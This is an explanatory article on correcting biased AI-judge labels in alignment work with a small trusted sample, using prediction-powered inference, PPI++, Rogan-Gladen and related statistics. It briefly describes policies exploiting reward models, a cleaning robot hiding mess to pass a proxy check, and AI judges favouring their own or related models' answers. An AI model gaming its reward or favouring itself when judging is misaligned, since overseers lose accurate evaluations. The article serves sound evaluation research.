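# Correcting abundant, unreliable feedback with a small set of trusted labels in AI alignment

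## Cheap labels, trusted labels and what can go wrong

AI alignment aims to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Much of the work depends on judging outputs, such as whether an answer is true or which of two replies a person would prefer. Developers use these judgments to evaluate models, by counting how often their answers pass, and to train them, by rewarding the answers that pass. A benchmark or training run can need many thousands of judgments, and careful ones from experts are expensive, so developers get most of them from cheaper sources, mainly other AI models, whose mistakes follow patterns.

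A common remedy in statistics and machine learning is to collect a few careful judgments, compare them with cheap ones on the same items, and use the difference to correct the other cheap judgments. A *trusted label* is a judgment that the developer treats as correct, usually from a careful human or a check that a computer can verify. A *proxy label* is a cheap judgment of the same quantity. The *trusted sample* is the small set of *n* items with trusted labels, while proxy labels cover *N* items, with *N* much larger than *n*.

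### Why trusted labels are scarce

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem, uses the example of an office-cleaning robot. The designer wants an office that the user would be happy with after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A mess hidden under the rug passes that test. The paper already outlined the remedy, which is to consult the true objective rarely and an imperfect proxy often, and to learn when the proxy is valid.

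Human labels are scarce partly because they are expensive. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs roughly $1 to $10 and an AI label less than a cent. Annotators for the multilingual benchmark in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) earned $25 an hour on average and needed 12 minutes per comparison, or about $5 per comparison. The gap was narrower in 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for one from GPT-4.

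The other part is difficulty, which a larger budget does not remove. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives book summaries and complex generated code as examples of outputs that people struggle to evaluate at all. Expert judgment can also be unreliable on important tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only an estimated 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

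Three substitutes for trusted labels are common. The most widespread is the *AI judge*, a language model that a developer prompts or trains to score or compare outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another, and the practice spread quickly. The second is crowd workers, who are cheaper than experts but less careful. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, compared the majority vote of online annotators with the researchers' own careful labels and found a kappa of 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). The third is a weaker model that labels training data for a stronger one, which researchers study as weak-to-strong generalization.

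### How comparisons become a training signal

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one or to give a consistent score. Much feedback therefore takes the form of *preference pairs*: a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r(x, y)* and the chance of winning depends only on the difference in scores:

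$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores.

A *reward model* is a network trained on preference pairs to output such a score. It is typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a second language model to give answers that score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, that developers add a penalty for moving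 far from the starting model because the trained model may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure, but an AI judge makes the comparisons. The name comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model picks the answer that better fits a written list of principles.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the best solution to the penalised problem relates an answer's reward to the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Developers can put this ratio into the formula above and fit the language model directly to the preference pairs. The pairs still determine what the model learns, so a flaw in the labels passes into the model with one fewer step in between.

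### Random error and bias

Proxy labels can have random or systematic errors, and collecting more labels averages out only the random ones. Suppose an AI judge approves 70% of a model's answers where careful experts would approve 60%. Chance moves the measured approval rate by about 5 points in either direction with 100 verdicts, and by about half a point with 10,000. The 10-point excess stays the same, so the developer ends up with a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. This excess is the *bias*, the average difference between proxy and trusted labels.

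Lambert's textbook gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI data is "low-noise and high-bias". Collecting more of the cheap AI data therefore won't remove its main error, which is bias.

Combining several different judges does little to cancel out their errors if they tend to fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each item was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models tended to fail on the same items, so their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's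 majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and its best single member was 71.8% accurate. Kohli estimates that adding more judges of the same sort would never raise the panel above about 2.6 effective votes.

### The known biases of AI judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in model judges that researchers have been measuring since: favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt, favouring longer answers, and favouring the judge's own outputs. They had too little data to determine whether judges favour their own outputs.

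Mikhailov and colleagues measured all three biases again in November 2026, with twelve judges and 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. When shown each pair in both orders, judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of cases and whichever came second in 4.2%. The preference for the first answer came mostly from weaker judges and was nearly absent in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and humans 60.2%, so people share most of the judges' apparent preference for length. The gap between judges and humans grew to 9.1 points on overall quality when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points.

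Newer models still favour their own answers when they act as judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own nearly three places higher. The physicians' review is incomplete, so these figures measure how far the judges differ from one another, not how far each is from the clinical truth.

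This list of habits is incomplete, and the habits vary by model. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five judges, but four of them clearly preferred text with markdown formatting to plain prose with identical content. Three favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward shorter ones. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction for AI judge bias. They have to measure the error for their own judge and task, which requires trusted labels.

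### The design and its assumptions

In its simplest form the correction has three steps:

1. Collect proxy labels on many items.
2. Obtain trusted labels on a few of the same items.
3. Work out the average error of the proxy on those few, and subtract it from the result for the many.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and an expert then checks 200 of them, drawn at random. The judge passes 83% of those 200 and the expert passes 73%, so the judge's pass rate is 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate for the whole set is 70%. The expert's labels alone would have given 73%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge's verdicts indicate that the 200 answers happened to be a little better than the rest. Statisticians call the general version of this calculation prediction-powered inference.

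The subtraction is essential. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that mixing a few human-labelled comparisons into many AI-labelled ones does not generally remove the bias. In the example above, pooling 200 expert verdicts with 9,800 from the judge would move the estimate by a fraction of a point.

The design assumes that the trusted labels are right. If they aren't, the correction moves the estimate toward the annotators' mistakes. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators disagree substantially on individual items, and that small leaderboards hide this disagreement. Even well-run projects leave it partly uncertain whether their labels are right. In *PRIMEAPE*, a single annotator labelled each comparison before someone else reviewed it, so nobody can compute how often two annotators would have agreed.

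The design also assumes that the trusted items represent the rest. This holds if they are drawn at random, but it may fail if they are a convenience sample or come from an old dataset in which a different model wrote the answers. A difference between the trusted sample and the items being corrected is called a *distribution shift*. Xia and colleagues handle one form of it by giving more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the pairs being corrected.

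Making labels more accurate can make the labeled items less representative. Baig and colleagues raised estimated agreement among their researchers from 53% to 77% by having them discuss disagreements, keeping only preferences they held with strong confidence, and dropping pairs with close scores. The remaining 92 pairs have better labels, but they are also the clear-cut cases, and a judge's error rate on them may be a poor guide to its error rate on the others.

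Finally, the proxy has to carry information about the trusted label. On those 92 pairs the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and almost all the models were hard to distinguish statistically from chance. Failure of this assumption does less damage than failure of the other two, because the corrected estimate still centres on the right answer, but the thousands of cheap labels add little or nothing to its precision. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that some versions of the method detect this and reduce the weight on the judge to near zero, which leaves the developer with roughly the estimate that the trusted sample alone would have given.

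### Measuring a model and training one

Measuring a model means estimating a rate or a ranking, and bias can seriously distort either one. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose prompt contained mostly "accept" examples accepted answers at a rate up to 29.5 points above the human consensus. But correction is also most reliable for measurement, because the model and the pool of questions stay fixed while the developer gathers labels, and the target is a single average. Trusted items drawn at random from that pool give an unbiased estimate of the judge's average error, whatever pattern its errors follow, and ordinary sampling theory gives the margin of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected rate is unbiased at every sample size. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*,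 tests on raw judge scores reported differences between systems where none existed, while the corrected tests kept these false positives at the intended rate.

Training a model means choosing its parameters, and knowing the judge's average error barely helps with that. If a judge overrates every answer by the same amount, subtracting that amount changes no ranking, and the trained model comes out the same. Training is harmed by error that varies from answer to answer. A judge that overrates long answers and underrates short ones to the same degree can have an average error of zero and still make the trained model long-winded. The trusted sample therefore has to reveal how the error depends on the answer, which is much more to learn from *n* items than a single average.

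Training also undermines the assumption that the trusted items represent the rest. It favours answers that score highly, either because they are good or because the judge overrates them. As training proceeds, the model gives more answers that the judge overrates, while the trusted labels describe answers it gave earlier. Guarantees for training exist in restricted settings. Xia and colleagues prove bounds for a corrected form of DPO, which learns from a fixed collection of pairs, but the bounds depend on how well the developer can estimate the weights for distribution shift and on how flexible the trained model is.

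## Theory: how a small trusted sample corrects an estimate

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's outputs a careful person would find acceptable. The true share, which the developer doesn't know, is 0.80. An AI judge scores 10,000 outputs. It passes 95% of the acceptable ones and correctly fails 70% of the unacceptable ones, which means that it wrongly passes the other 30%. Its overall pass rate is therefore

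$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.82$$

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18 / 10{,}000} \approx 0.004$. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.812 to 0.828 and does not contain the true value.

The developer also pays people to label 200 further outputs, drawn at random from the same source. The average of those labels is right on average, but its standard error is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20 / 200} \approx 0.028$, so the interval extends about 5.5 points either way. The judge scores these 200 as well. One way they could turn out is this:

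| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human finds acceptable | 148 | 8 | 156 |
| Human finds unacceptable | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| Total | 161 | 39 | 200 |

In this draw the humans accept 78.0% of the outputs and the judge passes 80.5%.

### Prediction-powered inference for an average

Let *Y* be the trusted label of an output and *F* the proxy label, each equal to 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. Let $\bar Y_n$ and $\bar F_n$ be their averages on the *n* trusted items, and $\bar F_N$ the average proxy label on the *N* other items. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the true rate $\theta$ by

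$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \bar F_N + (\bar Y_n - \bar F_n)$$

In the draw above, this gives 0.82 + (0.78 − 0.805) = 0.795. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and called the proxy's measured error the *rectifier*.

The proof that the estimate is unbiased takes two lines. Let *p* be the rate at which the judge passes outputs in the whole population. Averaged over all the samples the developer might have drawn, $\bar F_N$ and $\bar F_n$ both equal *p* and $\bar Y_n$ equals $\theta$, so

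$$E[\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}] = p + (\theta - p) = \theta$$

This argument does not use the judge's error rates. The term *p* cancels even if the judge overrates long answers, fails on one topic or answers at random. The argument does require that both sets of items come from the same population and that the judge scores them in the same way. A developer who tuned the judge's prompt on the same 200 items would break the second condition, because the judge would probably be more accurate on those items than on others.

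The two sets are separate draws, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\sigma^2_F}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{Y-F}}{n}$$

In the example the judge wrongly passes 6% of all outputs and wrongly fails 4%. The difference *Y* − *F* is therefore −1 on 6% of outputs, +1 on 4% and 0 on the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.0996. The variance of the estimate is 0.1476/10,000 + 0.0996/200 ≈ 0.00051, and the standard error is 0.023. (If the 200 came from among the 10,000 instead, the variance would be almost 2% lower.)

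Nearly all of that variance comes from the 200 trusted items. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the standard error would be 0.022. PPI improves on the human labels alone because the difference between the judge's verdict and the human label has a lower variance across items (0.0996) than the human label (0.16). With a poor enough judge, PPI does worse than the human labels alone. If the judge tossed a fair coin, PPI would remain unbiased, but its standard error would rise to 0.046, well above the 0.028 the developer would get by ignoring the judge.

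### Choosing how much weight to give the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem by adding a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar F_N - \bar F_n)$$

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In this form, the estimate starts from the human average and uses the judge only to adjust it. In the draw above, the judge passed 80.5% of the 200 and 82% of the others, so the formula raises the human average of 0.78 by $\lambda$ times 0.015. The difference in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance.

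The variance depends on the weight as follows:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n} + \lambda^2 \sigma_F^2\left(\frac1n + \frac1N\right) - \frac{2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,F)}{n}$$

This is a parabola in $\lambda$. Its lowest point is at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,F)}{(1+n/N)\,\sigma_F^2}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right)$$

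and $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and trusted labels. A squared correlation can't be negative, so the best weight never does worse than the human labels alone. It never does worse than plain PPI either, since a weight of 1 was among the options.

In the example, the covariance is 0.76 − 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.104, the correlation is 0.68 and the best weight is 0.69. The standard error falls to 0.021. Reaching the same standard error with human labels alone would take about 363 labels, an *efficiency factor* of 1.8.

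The best weight is below 1 because the judge's verdicts are partly noise. Of the outputs that the judge passes, 93% are acceptable, and of those it fails, 22% are. A "pass" therefore raises the chance that an output is acceptable by 70 points, not by 100, and a gap in pass rates between two samples deserves roughly the same discount. (The factor 1 + *n*/*N* lowers the weight a little further, because the 10,000 verdicts have some sampling error of their own.)

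The developer has to estimate the covariance from the trusted sample. In the draw above, the estimated weight is 0.75 and the tuned estimate is 0.791. When the trusted sample is large, the estimated weight is close to the best one, and the guarantee still holds. The abstract of *PPI++* makes a stronger claim, that its intervals "always improve" on those from the labeled data alone.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this isn't true of small samples. The weight has to be estimated from the same few trusted labels as the final estimate, and errors in the weight add variance. For normally distributed labels and unlimited proxy labels, they prove that tuning beats using the $n$ trusted labels alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. With 200 trusted labels the threshold is 0.07, well below the judge's correlation in the example. With 20 it is 0.24. In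 an example with yes-or-no labels, they also compared methods over a range of plausible proxy accuracies. With 20 trusted labels, no method was best across the whole range, but with 50 the tuned version was.

Mani and colleagues also found that using the same items to choose the weight and compute the estimate introduces a small bias and tends to make the intervals from the usual formulas too narrow. To correct this, they split the trusted sample in half, choose the weight on one half, apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. This removes the bias, but each weight is chosen using half as many labels, and the threshold for 200 normally distributed labels rises to 0.10.

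Correction also doesn't guarantee a closer answer. In the example, the raw judge's estimate is off by 0.02 plus a little chance error, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.0204. The tuned estimate with 200 trusted labels has a root-mean-square error of 0.0210, so it is very slightly less accurate on average. The developer can't know this without trusted labels, because it depends on the bias being as small as two points. The judge's own interval would still almost never contain the true rate, while the corrected interval would contain it about 95% of the time. The tuned estimate becomes more accurate than the raw one at a little over 210 trusted labels, and it keeps improving as the trusted sample grows.

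### Where the method came from

Survey statisticians had the same problem long before language models. In 1938 Jerzy Neyman published a theory of *double sampling*, in which a survey takes a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a small sample, then uses the cheap measurements to make the estimate from the small sample more precise. *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* describes this theory as Neyman's last contribution to survey sampling. Two-stage designs were soon used for other purposes too. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed one in 1946 to deal with people who don't respond. The survey first contacts everyone by mail, which is cheap, and then sends interviewers to some of those who didn't reply.

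Later survey work added predictions from statistical models. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the PPI estimate of a mean is the survey literature's *difference estimator*. Mani and colleagues point out that the tuned version is equivalent to the *generalized regression estimator*, which dates from 1976.

People who run computer simulations derived the same formula in a different way. To reduce the noise in a simulated average, they add a *control variate*, a quantity that has a known average of zero and is correlated with the noise. The bracket $\bar F_N - \bar F_n$ is a control variate. By 1981 Lavenberg and Welch had calculated how much precision is lost when the weight is estimated from the same data, assuming the data are normally distributed. Their result implies the same threshold of $1/\sqrt{n-2}$.

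A third line of work treats the 10,000 outputs as items whose human label is missing. In 1994 James Robins and colleagues developed estimators for missing data that combine a prediction of each missing label with the probability that a label was observed. Statisticians call these estimators *doubly robust*, because they give the right answer in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. A developer who draws the trusted items at random knows the probabilities exactly, so the estimate is right in large samples even if the predictions are wrong. *PPI++* shows that the standard doubly robust estimate of a mean is the weighted formula with $\lambda = 1/(1+n/N)$, or 0.98 in the example.

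The formula for a mean was already old in 2023, when Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues added a general procedure for using someone else's machine-learning model. They assume only that the model was trained on other data, and nothing about how it works or how accurate it is. They derive confidence intervals for a wide class of quantities, including in some cases where the trusted items and the others come from different populations.

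In tests on scientific data, the number of trusted labels the method saved depended heavily on the predictor. With protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, it needed 316 trusted labels to establish that certain chemical modifications are more common in disordered regions of proteins, while the classical method needed 799. In a study of income and health insurance, with predictions from a simpler model, it needed 5,569 and the classical method needed 6,653.

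### Quantiles and regression coefficients

An average can hide the outputs that a developer most wants to know about. Suppose the judge and the humans give scores from 0 to 100, and the developer wants to estimate the 10th percentile, the score that the worst tenth of outputs fall below. Subtracting the judge's average error wouldn't help much, because the judge may score good outputs accurately but bad ones far too high.

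The method avoids this problem by working with averages. For any candidate score, the share of outputs at or below it is an average of ones and zeros, which PPI can correct. Suppose 8% of the judge's 10,000 scores are at or below 40. On the trusted items, 12% of the human scores and 9% of the judge's scores are at or below 40. The corrected share is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%, so the estimated 10th percentile is a little below 40. The procedure repeats this calculation for a fine grid of candidates, and the confidence set contains every candidate whose corrected share is statistically compatible with 10%.

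Regression works similarly. Suppose the developer wants to know how acceptability changes with the length of an answer. The judge's verdicts on the 10,000 outputs give one slope, but the judge may simply like long answers. The developer then takes the trusted items and regresses the judge's *error*, *F* − *Y*, on length. If the first slope is 5 points per hundred words and the second is 3, the corrected slope is 2. In matrix notation, with $X$ and $\tilde X$ for the features of the trusted and the other items and $\dagger$ for the least-squares solution, the estimate is

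$$\hat\theta = \tilde X^{\dagger} \tilde F - X^{\dagger}(F - Y)$$

Means, quantiles and regression coefficients all have something in common: each is the value of $\theta$ that minimises an average loss. For a mean the loss is the squared distance from $\theta$ to the label. The general method corrects the loss itself:

$$L^{\text{PP}}(\theta) = \underbrace{\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_\theta(\tilde X_i, \tilde F_i)}_{\text{loss on proxy labels}} + \underbrace{\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell_\theta(X_i, Y_i) - \ell_\theta(X_i, F_i)\big]}_{\text{correction from trusted items}}$$

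For each fixed $\theta$ this is again an average plus a measured average error, so the two-line proof applies and the corrected loss is unbiased for the true one. (Methods that correct a model's training signal use the gradient of the same expression.)

The original procedure tested each possible value of $\theta$ separately. That is easy for a single percentile, but for a logistic regression with more than two or three coefficients the grid becomes far too large. *PPI++* instead minimises the corrected loss directly and puts error bars around the answer. It also applies the weight $\lambda$ to the proxy terms, as with a mean.

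### Training the judge on the trusted labels

Everything so far assumes that the judge existed before the developer collected the trusted sample. A developer with 200 careful labels will often also want to use them to improve the judge, for example by fine-tuning it. Using the same labels to improve the judge and to correct the estimate can hide the judge's bias. In the extreme case, the fine-tuned judge memorises the 200 answers. Its measured error on them is then zero, so the correction is zero, and any bias it has on the other 10,000 outputs stays in the estimate.

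The obvious solution is to split the sample, but if the developer trains on 100 labels and corrects with the other 100, the variance of the correction doubles. If the training didn't improve the judge in the example, the standard error of plain PPI would rise to 0.032, which is worse than averaging all 200 human labels without a judge. Splitting is worthwhile only if training on 100 labels makes the judge much more accurate.

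Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid the split. Applied to the example, with ten folds, their method works like this:

1. Divide the 200 trusted items into ten groups of 20.
2. Train ten versions of the judge, each on the 180 items outside one of the groups.
3. Measure each version's error on the 20 items it didn't see in training.
4. Have all ten versions label the 10,000 other outputs, and average their labels.
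5. Subtract the average of the 200 measured errors.

Every trusted label is used for both training and correction, but never to correct a judge that was trained on it. Each version of the judge was trained on neither its 20 held-out items nor the 10,000, so its average label is the same on both in expectation. The bias of each of the ten versions therefore cancels, and the estimate is unbiased.

Zrnic and Candès also prove a central limit theorem for the method, which lets them construct confidence intervals. They tested it by estimating how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using satellite images as the abundant data and between 319 and 957 trusted labels for parcels of land. Its intervals were narrower than those from a split sample or from the trusted labels alone. They also varied less between random draws, partly because the result no longer depended on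 which items were in the training half.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is, because the test they can afford to give everyone makes mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposed using it for AI judges.

Let *a* be the judge's true positive rate, the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, and *b* its false positive rate, the share of unacceptable outputs that it passes. The judge's overall pass rate is then

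$$p = \theta a + (1-\theta)\, b$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - b}{a - b}$$

The denominator *a* − *b* is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In the example, *J* is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, and the formula returns (0.82 − 0.30)/0.65 = 0.80, the true rate.

The first equation also shows that an uncorrected judge with these error rates overstates the quality of any model whose true rate is below about 0.86 and understates the quality of any model above that. It also shrinks the differences between models, so two models with true rates of 0.70 and 0.80 would appear only 6.5 points apart.

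In practice the developer has to estimate *a* and *b* from the trusted sample. In the draw above they are 148/156 = 0.949 and 13/44 = 0.295, and the corrected estimate is 0.803. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, with $n_1$ and $n_0$ for the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable trusted items:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{RG}}) \approx \frac{1}{(a-b)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\, b(1-b)}{n_0} + \frac{\theta^2\, a(1-a)}{n_1}\right]$$

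A random sample of 200 would contain about 160 acceptable outputs and 40 unacceptable ones. The standard error is then 0.031, so the corrected estimate is less precise than an estimate from the 200 human labels alone. The method uses those labels only to learn how the judge errs, and doesn't use their direct evidence about the true rate, which is that people accepted 78% of a random sample.

Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is good enough to overcome this handicap. If it is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable outputs and verdicts are unlimited, it has to be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to beat human labels at any true rate. At a true rate of 0.80 it has to be right about 89% of the time. (None of the seven judges they placed on this scale, using human votes from Chatbot Arena, was good enough.)

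They also suggest adjusting how many trusted items of each kind the sample contains. The developer uses the 40 unacceptable outputs to estimate the less certain of the judge's two error rates, so a sample with about 70 unacceptable outputs and 130 acceptable ones would be better, lowering the standard error to about 0.030. The developer can only aim for this split, because an output's label isn't known until a person has labeled it.

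### Which correction is more precise

On any given trusted sample, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is the weighted PPI formula with a particular weight. The judge's pass rate on the trusted items satisfies the same equation as before, with the estimated error rates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$: $\bar F_n = \bar Y_n \hat a + (1-\bar Y_n)\hat b$. Solving that for $\bar Y_n$ and subtracting the result from the Rogan-Gladen estimate gives

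$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \bar Y_n + \frac{1}{\hat a - \hat b}\,(\bar F_N - \bar F_n)$$

All the estimates that use human labels therefore differ only in how far they move the human average in response to the judge:

| Estimate | Weight on the judge | Standard error | Result in the draw above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | does not apply | 0.004 (bias 0.02) | 0.820 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.028 | 0.780 |
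| Tuned PPI | 0.69 (0.75 as estimated) | 0.021 | 0.791 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 0.023 | 0.795 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1/0.65 = 1.54 | 0.031 | 0.803 |

Rogan-Gladen is closest to the truth in this draw by chance, but over many draws it would be the least precise of the corrected estimates. The best weight is the difference in the probability of being acceptable between items the judge passes and items it fails, reduced slightly for sampling error, so it can't exceed 1. The Rogan-Gladen weight is at least 1 if the judge is better than chance, and it grows without limit as the judge gets closer to chance. Plain PPI's weight is between these two, so it is closer to the bottom of the parabola than Rogan-Gladen's.

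*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, provided the trusted items are a random sample and the judge is imperfect but better than chance. This holds whatever the true rate and the judge's two error rates. The gap is widest for weak judges. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time on both kinds of output, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI. Weak judges also make the Rogan-Gladen estimate noticeably biased when there are only about 20 trusted labels, because the method divides by a small, uncertain number.

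The same analysis shows that for yes-or-no labels, no well-behaved estimator has lower variance than tuned PPI in large samples, unless it uses information beyond these two kinds of label, such as the topic of each output.

This is no longer true for scores. A single weight assumes that each extra point from the judge reflects the same increase in true quality, but a step from 4 to 5 may reflect a much larger increase than a step from 1 to 2. The paper simulates a judge that sorts outputs into three grades, and moves the true quality of the top grade progressively further from that of the other two. All the corrected estimates kept valid intervals. The narrowest came from methods that first learned the average true quality at each grade and then applied the correction.

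### When the mix of good and bad outputs changes

PPI's advantage in precision depends on a random trusted sample. Suppose instead that the developer reuses 200 labels from last year, when only 60% of outputs were acceptable. The judge would pass 69% of those older outputs, and it passes 82% of the new ones. On average, the human labels alone now give 0.60. Plain PPI adds the difference between the judge's two pass rates, which gives 0.60 + 0.13 = 0.73 and is still 7 points too low. Rogan-Gladen gives 0.60 + 0.13/0.65 = 0.80, which is correct.

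The larger weight is what makes the difference. When the true rate differs between two sets of outputs, the judge's pass rate differs by only *J* times as much. Dividing by *J* recovers the full difference. For a general weight $\lambda$, with $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for the true rate in the trusted sample, the remaining bias is

$$(1 - \lambda J)\,(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta)$$

This is zero only if the mix hasn't changed or $\lambda = 1/J$. A developer who is sure that the trusted sample is random should therefore prefer tuned PPI. One who is reusing old labels may do better with Rogan-Gladen, despite its extra variance.

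This requires the judge's two error rates to be the same in both sets. In symbols, $\Pr(F \mid Y)$ stays fixed while $\Pr(Y)$ may change, which statisticians call *label shift*. PPI instead requires the average error *F* − *Y* to be the same in both sets. A change in $\Pr(Y)$ generally alters that average, even if the judge hasn't changed.

The 2023 paper on PPI included a version for label shift, which extends the Rogan-Gladen calculation to any number of categories. Angelopoulos and colleagues used trusted labels from 2013 with this version to count plankton in images from 2014, when plankton made up a different share of the particles. The corrected interval contained the true count, unlike the interval from uncorrected predictions.

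Plankton probably look much the same from one year to the next, but outputs from different AI models may not, so the judge's error rates can change along with the mix of good and bad outputs. Suppose a newer model produces the same share of good outputs, but its bad ones are more persuasive and the judge passes 40% of them instead of 30%. The judge's pass rate rises from 0.82 to 0.84, and a Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates gives (0.84 − 0.30)/0.65 = 0.83, up from 0.80. The estimate rises by more than the pass rate because dividing by *J* also magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

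*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that when developers use a single set of error rates to correct a comparison between two models, the bias in the comparison is proportional to 1/*J*. In a simulation where *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw verdicts.

Gaps of that size occur in practice. Fiedler had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject benchmark. On biology questions, the judges' *J* values were 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models made the estimated difference in accuracy negative with high confidence, when the true difference was positive.

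Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model, with an interval for the difference, before sharing error rates between them. An interval that excludes zero rules out sharing, but sharing may still be unsafe when the interval includes zero, because the trusted sample may be too small to detect a difference. The check also requires trusted labels for every model compared, which reduces the number of labels that sharing saves.

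## Theory: how many trusted labels are needed, and on which items

In the running example, 10,000 verdicts from the judge made 200 trusted labels as precise as 363 would have been on their own. Ten million verdicts would raise that figure only to 369. The efficiency factor of tuned PPI, which is the variance of the human average divided by the variance of the corrected estimate, has a ceiling:

$$\text{efficiency factor} = \frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

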